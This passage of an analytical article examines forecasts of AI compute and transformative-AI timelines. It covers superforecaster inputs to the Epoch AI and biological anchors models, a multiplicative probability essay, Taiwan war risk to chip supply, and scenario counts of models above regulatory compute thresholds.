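In a later update, in October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth to 146–246% a year and slightly raised its range for algorithmic progress. At the midpoints, these changes add about 0.31 OOMs a year, not much less than the 0.36 that the superforecasters' inputs subtract. But because of the convexity shown in the worked example, the update moved the median only seven years earlier, to 2029, while the superforecasters' inputs delayed it by 29 years.

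The dates are less certain than they look. Each figure is an average of five model runs. Three of roughly 50 runs gave a result after 2100, decades away from the others. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar consulted Epoch AI and excluded these three as a probable glitch. Three days after they published, Epoch AI fixed two bugs, one of which had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations.

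### Why the same people said 3.75%

In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Epoch AI's timeline model gives 53% when run with their own inputs. Experts gave a median of 16%, and the model gives 65% with their inputs.

Some of this gap comes from the definition. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year was at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. Superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13% by 2070, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. That definition is closer to what Epoch AI's model is meant to predict. The drop from 53% to 13% is about fourfold, and the drop from 13% to 3.75% is another three- to fourfold. So in proportional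 terms, roughly half of the disagreement is about whether enough compute would produce AGI by 2070, and the other half is about whether AGI would make the economy grow that fast.

The model doesn't account for either doubt, since it counts transformative AI as achieved as soon as effective compute exceeds the requirement. One way to include them is to assign some probability to the model being right and the rest to no transformative AI by 2070. A superforecaster would have to give the model a weight of only 7% to turn 53% into 3.75%, while an expert would give it about 25%.

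Slow inputs lowered the probability by 2070 from 76% to 53%, but they were the smaller source of the superforecasters' pessimism. Doubts about the model itself would have to account for the rest. A downside scenario could therefore reflect most of these forecasters' pessimism without changing any growth rates.

The 3.75% estimate is itself shaky. In the same survey, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which should be at least as likely as the same growth by 2070. A differently worded question produced much higher estimates. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would do so by 2100.

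### From answers to growth rates

Each forecaster in the tournament gave five percentiles for each date rather than a growth rate. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar took the group's median answer for the 5th percentile and for the 95th. They then calculated how fast each median grew between 2024 and 2050, and used the two rates as the ends of the range. Taking medians, like any pooling of percentiles, hides much of the disagreement between forecasters.

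But growth in the 5th and 95th percentiles of spending can understate the range of growth rates that forecasters consider possible. The 95th percentile was about $70 million in 2024, and growth of 11% a year takes it to about $1 billion in 2050. Someone who expects $35 million in 2024 but thinks $1 billion is possible in 2050 has allowed for growth of 14% a year. The 5th percentile rises from about $10 million to $50 million, and reaching $50 million from $35 million takes growth of only 1.4% a year. The same answers could therefore support a range of 1.4% to 14% instead of 6.4% to 11%. Epoch AI's range would still lie entirely above it, but very slow growth would be more probable.

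Using one growth rate for all 26 years also makes the superforecasters look more pessimistic about the 2020s than they were. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 was about $100 million, which implies growth of 19% a year from 2024 and much slower growth afterwards. At a constant 8.7% a year, the middle of the model's range, that run would cost only $58 million.

The estimates for algorithmic progress followed a similar pattern. The superforecasters' median answers implied that the compute needed for the ImageNet task would halve every 1.6 years. This is progress of 0.19 OOMs a year, near the top of their range of 0.09 to 0.20. A normal distribution fitted to that range is centred at about 0.145, so the model's typical rate is about a quarter slower than the forecasters' own.

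ImageNet is also an odd measure for this purpose. If researchers lose interest in training cheap image classifiers, progress on ImageNet stops, but that isn't evidence about language models. Some of the teams' lowest forecasts were based on that loss of interest. Epoch AI's default rate also came from image recognition, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But Epoch AI used a study of historical progress in the whole field, published two months after the tournament closed, whereas the forecasters were predicting the results of one rarely updated list.

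A deeper problem is that the superforecasters' low forecasts of spending growth may be inconsistent with the model's assumption that enough compute produces transformative AI. They expected developers to spend little on larger models because they doubted that such models would be worth much. If the model's assumption were true, companies would probably notice the growing value of their systems and spend more. A commenter on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023) made this point about another model, saying that forecasters who accepted its compute requirement would probably also have forecast higher spending.

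### The same forecasts in Cotra's model

That other model is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the compute requirement by comparison with natural processes, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the total over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the estimates run from about 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end for a lifetime to 10⁵² at the high end for evolution. The model then estimates when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.

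In July 2023, a month before the Direct Approach exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into this model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The doubling time for spending rose from 2.5 to 8.4 years, and the halving time for the price of compute rose from 2.5 to 4.1 years. The probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date for it to become affordable moved from 2050 to about 2090.

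One input moved in the opposite direction. Cotra had assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied 1.6 years. The same ImageNet forecast was therefore optimistic in Cotra's model and pessimistic in Epoch AI's. Whether a borrowed input belongs in a downside scenario depends on what it replaces. (Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress than the ImageNet data showed, because a broad capability is harder to optimise for than a narrow benchmark. Applying a similar correction to the superforecasters' figure hardly changed the result.)

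This exercise also included a "most conservative" case, which combined the 5th percentiles for spending and efficiency with the 95th percentile for chip prices. It gave a 7% probability by 2050, and the matching "most aggressive" case gave 32%. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar treat the two cases as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval, which is accurate only if the three inputs are almost perfectly correlated. If they were independent, the chance of all three being as bad as in the conservative case, or worse, would be 1 in 8,000.

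Both exercises kept the original compute requirements because the tournament had no question about them. Hadshar's critic in the comments considers the compute requirement by far the most important input to Cotra's model, and gets a median of around 2030 by changing it alone. Hadshar agrees that it matters more, but replies that a delay from 2050 to 2090 is large for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement.

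### How the forecasts have done

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

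| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not beat it. This weakens the case for replacing Epoch AI's extrapolated trends with the group's judgment, although many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities, which favour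 simple extrapolation.

Sarma and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI benchmark results by more than any other group. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the two inputs, but there is direct evidence on spending. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 cost $40–50 million to train in 2022, which is more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. The training run ended before the tournament did, but the superforecasters could not have known about it because OpenAI had not announced the model. A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, resolved at $178 million for the first year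 it covered. That is about two and a half times the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024, although the sources count costs differently.

Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That puts it at $400–500 million.

| Cost of the largest run | Superforecasters' median | Their 95th percentile |
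|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | $70 million |
| 2030 | about $100 million | $250 million |
| 2050 (calculated from the growth rates) | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

The largest training run in mid-2026 had already passed the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 and their median for 2050. Even if spending never grew again, it would stay above the path they thought most likely.

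The tenfold increase since GPT-4's release in 2023 means the record cost roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI reports a faster trend for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. Both rates are above the top of Epoch AI's original range of 34% to 91.4%, which supposedly represented the continuation of past trends, so the more optimistic estimate in this comparison was also too low.

Commenters on Hadshar's post disagree about how much blame the superforecasters deserve. One points out that they made their forecasts before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI, and calls the numbers low "but not ridiculous". The critic replies that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. Hadshar, who was then working with the Forecasting Research Institute, prefers to ignore the tournament's long-run spending forecasts. With Hadshar's own best guesses,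 Cotra's model gives a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's original inputs.

The algorithmic input has held up better, though it was probably too low. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, or 0.48 OOMs. That is more than twice the top of the superforecasters' range, and some of the estimates in the previous section are higher still. But Dwarkesh Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57-fold a year in experiments with small models, or 0.20 OOMs, which is just inside the range. A forecaster could still defend 0.20 as a pessimistic value for algorithmic progress. Spending growth of 11% a year could be a pessimistic value only if the starting point were several hundred million dollars rather than $35 million.

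## Multiplying the probabilities of wars, shortages and other disruptions

The superforecasters' slow forecasts came from lower growth rates. A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, did this in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely", a 2023 essay they entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

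| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
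| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the pessimism comes from the technical and industrial conditions, which bring the probability down to 1.1% before considering the five possible disruptions. The disruptions then reduce it by a factor of only 2.7.

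### What the multiplication assumes

Forecasters can multiply probabilities this way even when the events are related. For two conditions A and B,

probability of both = probability of A × probability of B if A happens

With ten conditions, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have already come true. Suppose cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If cheap AGI would make chip factories so profitable that the expansion became 90% likely, the chance of both is 45%. Multiplying the two separate estimates gives only 25%.

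Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they adjusted their probabilities for the earlier conditions. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than it would be without those conditions. They also assume that a world close to transformative AGI has higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

The adjustment is hard to make because people tend to picture the present, and each extra condition gives the forecaster another chance to make this mistake. Erich Grunewald, commenting on the essay, doubted that a severe depression would be nearly as likely as in the past if AI were already doing much of the world's work.

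The product also covers only the route that the list describes, so the true probability is higher if transformative AGI could arrive without one of the ten conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by keeping the conditions general. They make only one firm assumption about technology, which is that AGI in 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories.

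### How ten reasonable numbers give a tiny one

Several commenters accused the essay of the "multiple-stage fallacy", the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for splitting an outcome into so many stages that it looks unlikely whatever the truth is. Ten conditions at 58% each give the essay's 0.4%. To reach 10% overall, they would have to average 79%. Someone who thinks transformative AGI is as likely as not would have to average 93% across all ten.

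Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any such calculation "is almost fated to produce low odds", and invite readers to substitute their own numbers. If each probability is 10 percentage points higher, capped at 100%, the product rises from 0.4% to 2.3%. If each condition is half as likely to fail, so that 60% becomes 80%, the product rises to 12%.

One commenter defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. They multiply the share who complete each step, and the result is usually fairly accurate. But a business can measure those shares, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to rely on judgment for all ten of their probabilities.

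The 16% for running costs lowers the product more than any other number. It depends on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that by this standard AI systems had already become far more efficient than biology at tasks such as vision. Sanders said he and his co-author could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. The final probability would then be 0.6–0.9%.

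The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the list includes events that could knock the world off track but none that could put it back on. Ngo suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of making up for a missing condition, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The overall probability is then

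0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = about 14%

Even at 1% each, such events would raise the total to about 3%. Sanders replied that the essay had not explicitly allowed for them and that including them was "very reasonable". Ngo conceded that getting the world back on track might be harder than derailing it, because a world that is off track could be decades behind. Still, a list of only bad surprises will tend to give too low a probability. Grunewald, for instance, thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

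### Disruptions that delay and disruptions that stop

Christiano also couldn't tell what event the 70% for war referred to, since a war wouldn't make AGI impossible. Sanders explained that it was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace.

A number defined this way depends on the deadline and on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose that without a war, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2034 to 2043. A five-year delay would push half of those cases past the 2043 deadline, and a two-year delay would push a fifth. If AGI would otherwise arrive between 2029 and 2033, neither delay would make it miss the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive late in the period if it arrived at all, so they thought a delay of a few years had about an even chance of making it miss the deadline. A forecaster who expects AGI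 around 2032 therefore can't use their 70%.

A disruption that stops progress permanently lowers the probability for every later date as well. The essay mostly describes delays, although the table doesn't show this. Its five disruption probabilities multiply to 38%. If every disruption were permanent, and as likely in other futures as in those on track for 2043, the chance of transformative AGI could never exceed 38%. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 41% by 2100. (For 2053, Sanders offered a quick guess of 3%.)

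A compute forecast is clearer when the forecaster estimates the delay from a disruption directly. This requires estimating the probability of the disruption, how much production it would remove and how long production would take to recover.

### How a yearly risk builds up

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the rate h stays constant,

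chance within n years = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The essay uses a 0.5% chance of a depression each year, or about 10% over 20 years. The 95% in the table therefore implies that about half of those depressions would delay AGI past 2043. Grunewald thought it more realistic that one in ten would cause such a delay, since earlier financial crises had barely affected research or the growth of AI models.

| Hazard rate per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
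|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The longer a milestone takes, the more time there is for a disruption to delay it. If a disruption has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs before the milestone is 14% for a milestone three years away and 40% for one ten years away. Slow growth in compute or algorithms therefore makes a further delay from war more likely, so a model that samples the two delays independently will underestimate the chance of very long delays.

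The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters have neglected the risk of a war over Taiwan. They could reasonably ignore a war unrelated to AI when many of them expected an AI takeoff around 2027, but that became harder to justify as forecasts moved into the 2030s. According to the essay, forecasters who leave out such shocks should say so and, ideally, estimate how likely the shocks are.

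### The odds of a war over Taiwan

The same essay reports odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of 22% that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% that it would do so before 2030. The essay gives President Xi Jinping's age as 72, so these odds date from between June 2025 and June 2026. Its writer thought the 22% might be slightly high and had bet accordingly.

Together the two figures imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year for 2028 and 2029. If there is a 78% chance of no invasion by the end of 2027 and a 63% chance of none by the end of 2029, the risk over those two years, given no earlier invasion, is 1 − 63/78, or 19%. If the annual rate continued, the chance of an invasion would pass 60% by the start of 2035.

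Metaculus forecasts were lower. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* quotes figures, from September 2025 or earlier, of 20–50% for some kind of Chinese military intervention by 2035, or 2–7% a year over ten years. An intervention could be much more limited than an invasion, so its probability should be higher than an invasion's. Yet even the top of this range is below Manifold's rate, so at least one of the two sources must be badly wrong. A forecaster might reasonably try rates of 2%, 5% and 10% to see how much the result changes.

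According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*, US intelligence agencies think China will be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027. The agencies did not say that China would invade then, though people sometimes quote the year as a forecast of war.

China had not invaded by December 2026, so part of the period that the Manifold odds covered has already passed. Someone starting a forecast now should use the hazard rate instead of the original 22% or 37%. At 10% a year, the chance of an invasion before 2030 is about 27%.

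### What a war would do to the supply of chips

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?* explains that no other company can make chips as advanced as TSMC's at scale. A war could destroy TSMC's Taiwanese factories or cut them off, leaving the United States with TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce. "Taiwan war timelines" expects Chinese chip production to suffer less, but China's chips are less advanced. The effect on the balance of compute between the two countries would depend largely on how quickly each could expand its own production, and the essay calls for someone to model this.

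The remaining factories might struggle too. ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* points out that Taiwanese companies also dominate many smaller parts of the supply chain, particularly specialised materials. Much of TSMC's expertise belongs to a fairly small number of engineers, most of them in Taiwan. "Taiwan war timelines" gives this as one reason China probably wouldn't gain much by capturing the factories.

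Estimates of the recovery time differ by a factor of nine. "Taiwan war timelines" cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. ChinaTalk predicted that global production would fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years". The two estimates measure different things. A competitor might match TSMC's technology within two years but need much longer to match its output, and a compute forecast depends on output.

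Sanders gave a similar explanation when a commenter asked why Samsung couldn't replace TSMC. Nvidia would have to outbid Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and wait for the factories to reduce their defect rates. Samsung would also need new factories, because TSMC's other customers would be looking for capacity at the same time. Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to delay transformative AGI by a few years.

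### From a war to a distribution for compute

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales. (The other numbers in this example are illustrative.) After five years without a war, the stock is 98 times larger. Now suppose a war starts after two years. The surviving factories produce at a constant rate until the industry recovers, when production resumes at its pre-war level and grows as before. The table shows how much larger the stock is after five years.

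| Share of production lost | Recovery after 20 months | No recovery within the five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 times | 12 times |
| 80% | 22 times | 8.5 times |
| 100% | 21 times | 6.3 times |

The length of the disruption matters much more than the share of production lost. Even if half of production survives, the stock grows only 12-fold without a recovery, because most of the 98-fold growth expected without a war would have come from factories and chip designs that did not yet exist when the war began. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into estimating the recovery time than the output of Arizona and Intel, although surviving factories could also shorten the recovery.

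The war's start date matters mainly if production doesn't recover. In that case, each year of normal growth before the war makes the final stock about 2.5 times larger. If production recovers after 20 months, and before the five years end, the final stock is nearly the same whenever the war starts.

To turn this into an input distribution, a forecaster could put the chance of war within the five years at 20%, or about 4.4% a year, and assume for simplicity that war always starts after two years and removes 80% of production. If recovery takes 20 months in 12% of all cases and more than three years in 8%, growth in the stock has a median of 98-fold, a 10th percentile of 22-fold and a 5th percentile of 8.5-fold.

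This is a mixture with weights set by judgment, as in the worked example. Lowering the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year would give the same average gain on a logarithmic scale, but would leave out the 8% chance of a nearly complete halt.

The example leaves out the effect on demand. Tom's Hardware quotes Lien Hsien-ming, the president of a Taiwanese economic research institute, who estimates that the loss of chips would reduce global output by about 6–10%. AI companies would then find it harder to raise money while chips were scarce. The 2023 essay treats war and depression as separate conditions, and Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century had been fairly independent. Another commenter disagreed and saw the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War as closely connected.

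Overlap between disruptions would raise the essay's final probability only slightly. If every severe depression came with a war, the probability of avoiding both would be 70% instead of 66.5%. But a war combined with a depression would probably last longer than either alone, and long disruptions damage compute growth the most.

### The 2023 judgments in late 2026

None of the essay's five disruptions had stopped the growth of AI by late 2026, but this is weak evidence about whether its probabilities were right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world on track for transformative AGI, or about 2.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of no severe war in the three and a half years since publication was 91%. At 10% a year, it would still have been 69%. The absence of a severe war is therefore only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

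The expansion of chip production has gone well so far, but SemiAnalysis recently cut its forecasts, so growth is less certain to continue at this pace. The essay's 46% referred to an expansion large enough for AI to do most human work, which is still a long way off.

Doubts about software have held up less well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario far faster than anything Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered likely. This is evidence against their 60% probability for algorithms and perhaps against their 40% for fast learning. It has less bearing on robots or the cost of automating physical jobs.

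Changes in expert opinion are a less reliable test, because the essay would have looked more or less reasonable depending on the month. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes how short timelines became popular in early 2025, lost support later that year and regained it in early 2026.

In the comments, Sanders said they would become more pessimistic about AGI if self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks and unusual situations in 2030, and much more optimistic if the taxis could by then quickly learn to drive in new places with unfamiliar signs and rules, and were spreading rapidly across all countries.

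## Conservative scenarios from Epoch AI, GovAI and the OECD

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave every condition on their list a probability. A forecaster can also build a conservative scenario by choosing a set of slow values and working out what follows, without saying how likely the scenario is. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this. Its question matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶.

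If training runs keep growing, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's records of large models include two from 2020 that were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and more than 40 from 2023. A regulator would have less work in the slow scenario because fewer models would cross the threshold.

### From the largest training run to a count

Epoch AI's model has six inputs. Three are the usual factors that determine the compute of the largest training run: the price of the chip cluster, performance per dollar and training length. The other three describe the rest of the field: the number of notable models published that year, the number that use more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute across models. The program draws the year's models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

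A model is notable if, for example, it sets a performance record, costs a lot to train or has many users. Later versions built on the same base model don't count separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model.

Only three inputs differ between the scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
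| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, AI progress disappoints, and nobody pays for much larger ones. Epoch AI assumed that investment would level off rather than fall, because training compute had grown for 15 years and companies had announced large building plans. A forecaster worried about a crash would need a lower value.

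The conservative projection for the number of notable models assumes linear growth. A straight line that adds three or four models a year fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential curve does, but the exponential fits better when the data start in 2000. The choice between projecting 68 and 162 notable models for 2030 therefore depends partly on which years of data are included.

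This choice affects the result more than the $30 billion does. By 2030 a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be ordinary, so most models above that threshold would be far from the frontier. Epoch AI found that the number of models above the threshold then depends more on how many models developers publish, and on how compute is spread among them, than on investment. Much of the drop from 235 to 61 is therefore a forecast of fewer notable models rather than a slowdown in compute.

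Even the median scenario is slower than the historical trend. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cluster cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and that this figure had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly $730 billion by the start of 2030. The median scenario's $200 billion requires growth of only 2.3-fold a year.

### A poll and a power check

In one of two tests of its values, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff in March 2025 for a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for two of the inputs, investment in 2028 and the number of models near the largest training run in 2027. The scenarios roughly match the average answers. This is some reassurance, but the staff knew the same data as the colleagues who built the model and probably shared many of their assumptions.

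Epoch AI also checked whether each scenario was physically feasible by adding up the compute of every model in it and estimating how much power the necessary chips would draw. In its first drafts, the largest cluster cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Both implied more power than seemed feasible by 2030, so Epoch AI cut the costs to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The median scenario then needed about 50 gigawatts for training, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI to use by 2030. The aggressive scenario still needed 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely.

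A power check can only rule out scenarios that are too fast. The $30 billion figure passed easily, but $10 billion or $3 billion would have passed too, so the conservative scenario is based only on judgment.

### An 80% interval that covers less than half the uncertainty

Epoch AI gives each scenario an 80% interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the three inputs that don't vary between scenarios. It says this plainly, but a reader who sees only the chart could easily mistake the median scenario's interval for an overall forecast.

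Suppose a forecaster gives the conservative and aggressive scenarios a 20% chance each and the median scenario 60%. (These weights are illustrative, since Epoch AI gives none.) If the three ranges of outcomes don't overlap, the median scenario's 80% interval has a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) of containing the true count.

With the same weights, the overall 80% interval runs from 61 to 528. Half of the conservative scenario's 20% weight lies below its central count of 61, so 61 is the 10th percentile of the mixture. The same reasoning gives 528 as the 90th. Almost all of the interval's width comes from inputs that the published intervals hold fixed.

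Those weights may be too high for the outer scenarios, because each combines three extreme values, like the "most conservative" run of Cotra's model. The values may even make each other less likely. If the largest cluster stayed at $30 billion, more companies could afford to match it, and the frontier would probably have more competitors. Epoch AI concedes that low investment with few competitors "isn't necessarily likely", and chose the combination because it gives the lowest counts, so the result is closer to a lower bound than to a 1-in-10 case.

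Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, its forecast of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. But these tests extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so they provide little evidence about the investment assumption behind the conservative scenario.

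### Kumar and Manning's single distribution

A month earlier, Kumar and Manning (2025) had forecast the same kind of count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but without named scenarios. Their model, which Kumar built during a fellowship at GovAI, draws its uncertain inputs at random and produces a single 90% interval for each forecast. They forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10²⁵ FLOP (103 to 306).

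Epoch AI starts from the largest training run, whereas Kumar and Manning start from all the compute that AI uses. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

They had two conflicting estimates of how fast total compute would grow. Training compute in their data had grown 6.3-fold a year, while AI 2027's compute forecast implied 3.4-fold, based on a stock of chips growing 2.25-fold a year and a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the share of that stock used for AI. They gave the second estimate three times the weight because they trusted it more, which produces growth of 4.1-fold a year. They call this weighting subjective and test alternatives. The median number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 falls from 81 to 64 if the slower estimate gets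 nine-tenths of the weight, and rises to 101 if the two are weighted equally.

The weighted average hides the disagreement between the two estimates, as it did when Tadepalli pooled four studies of algorithmic progress. Kumar and Manning draw growth from a normal distribution centred on 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fewer than 1 draw in 100,000 reaches 6.3, even though that estimate has a quarter of the weight in the average. Slow growth also gets little probability. The world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025. If the share in use for AI stayed constant, the compute that AI used also grew threefold, which is roughly a 1-in-70 event in the model. A mixture of the two estimates, each with its own spread, would have given more probability to both fast and slow growth.

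### Why the count depends on the top of the distribution

Another uncertain input is the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest run. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 used 15%. Kumar and Manning left out 2018, when one model used 78%, and judged that the shares in other years were spread fairly evenly between 10% and 50%. They then lowered the bottom of the range to 5%, because low shares strongly affect the results and they expected more companies to compete at the frontier.

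Kumar and Manning were sensible to widen the range, since they often had only six data points. If years are interchangeable, there is a 1-in-7 chance that the next one will be lower than all six before it, and the same chance that it will be higher than all six. But they extended the range only at the lower end, and they lowered the upper end by dropping 2018.

Which end is pessimistic depends on the threshold. In their data, models up to a tenth of the size of the largest use about a tenth of the compute, and models up to a hundredth of its size use about a hundredth. Equal steps in model size therefore receive equal amounts of compute, and the same amount pays for twice as many models if each is half as large. Adding up the models from the threshold to the largest run gives a simple approximation:

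new models above the threshold each year ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ largest-model share

For a typical share of 16%, the approximation gives about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16. The table applies the approximation to other cases. In each, the largest run is the share multiplied by the year's total training compute.

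| Total training compute ÷ threshold | Share 5% | Share 16% | Share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 32 | 12 |

In the first row, even the largest run falls below the threshold at a share of 5%, so the count is zero. In the other rows, the same low share gives the highest count because developers divide the compute among many runs that all exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning's results show the same reversal on a smaller scale. When they drew the share from a distribution with a higher median, the 2028 count above 10²⁶ fell from 81 to 68, while the count above 10²⁸ rose from 3 to 4.

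The approximation also shows that a compute slowdown matters most when the largest run is close to the threshold. Suppose the share is 16% and the largest run is five times the threshold. Halving the largest run then cuts the count from 10 to 6. If the largest run is 500 times the threshold, halving it cuts the count only from 39 to 35. A forecaster counting models near the frontier therefore needs a good estimate of the few largest runs much more than of the typical model.

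Some proposed rules would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. The number of models covered doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, so a slowdown would leave the regulator's workload about the same.

Kumar and Manning tested their model on data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold, but the evidence is weaker than that because they had used data from the same years to set the model's inputs.

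### The OECD's stalled and slower futures

The OECD took a third approach and described its scenarios in words. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adopted all four. That report was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

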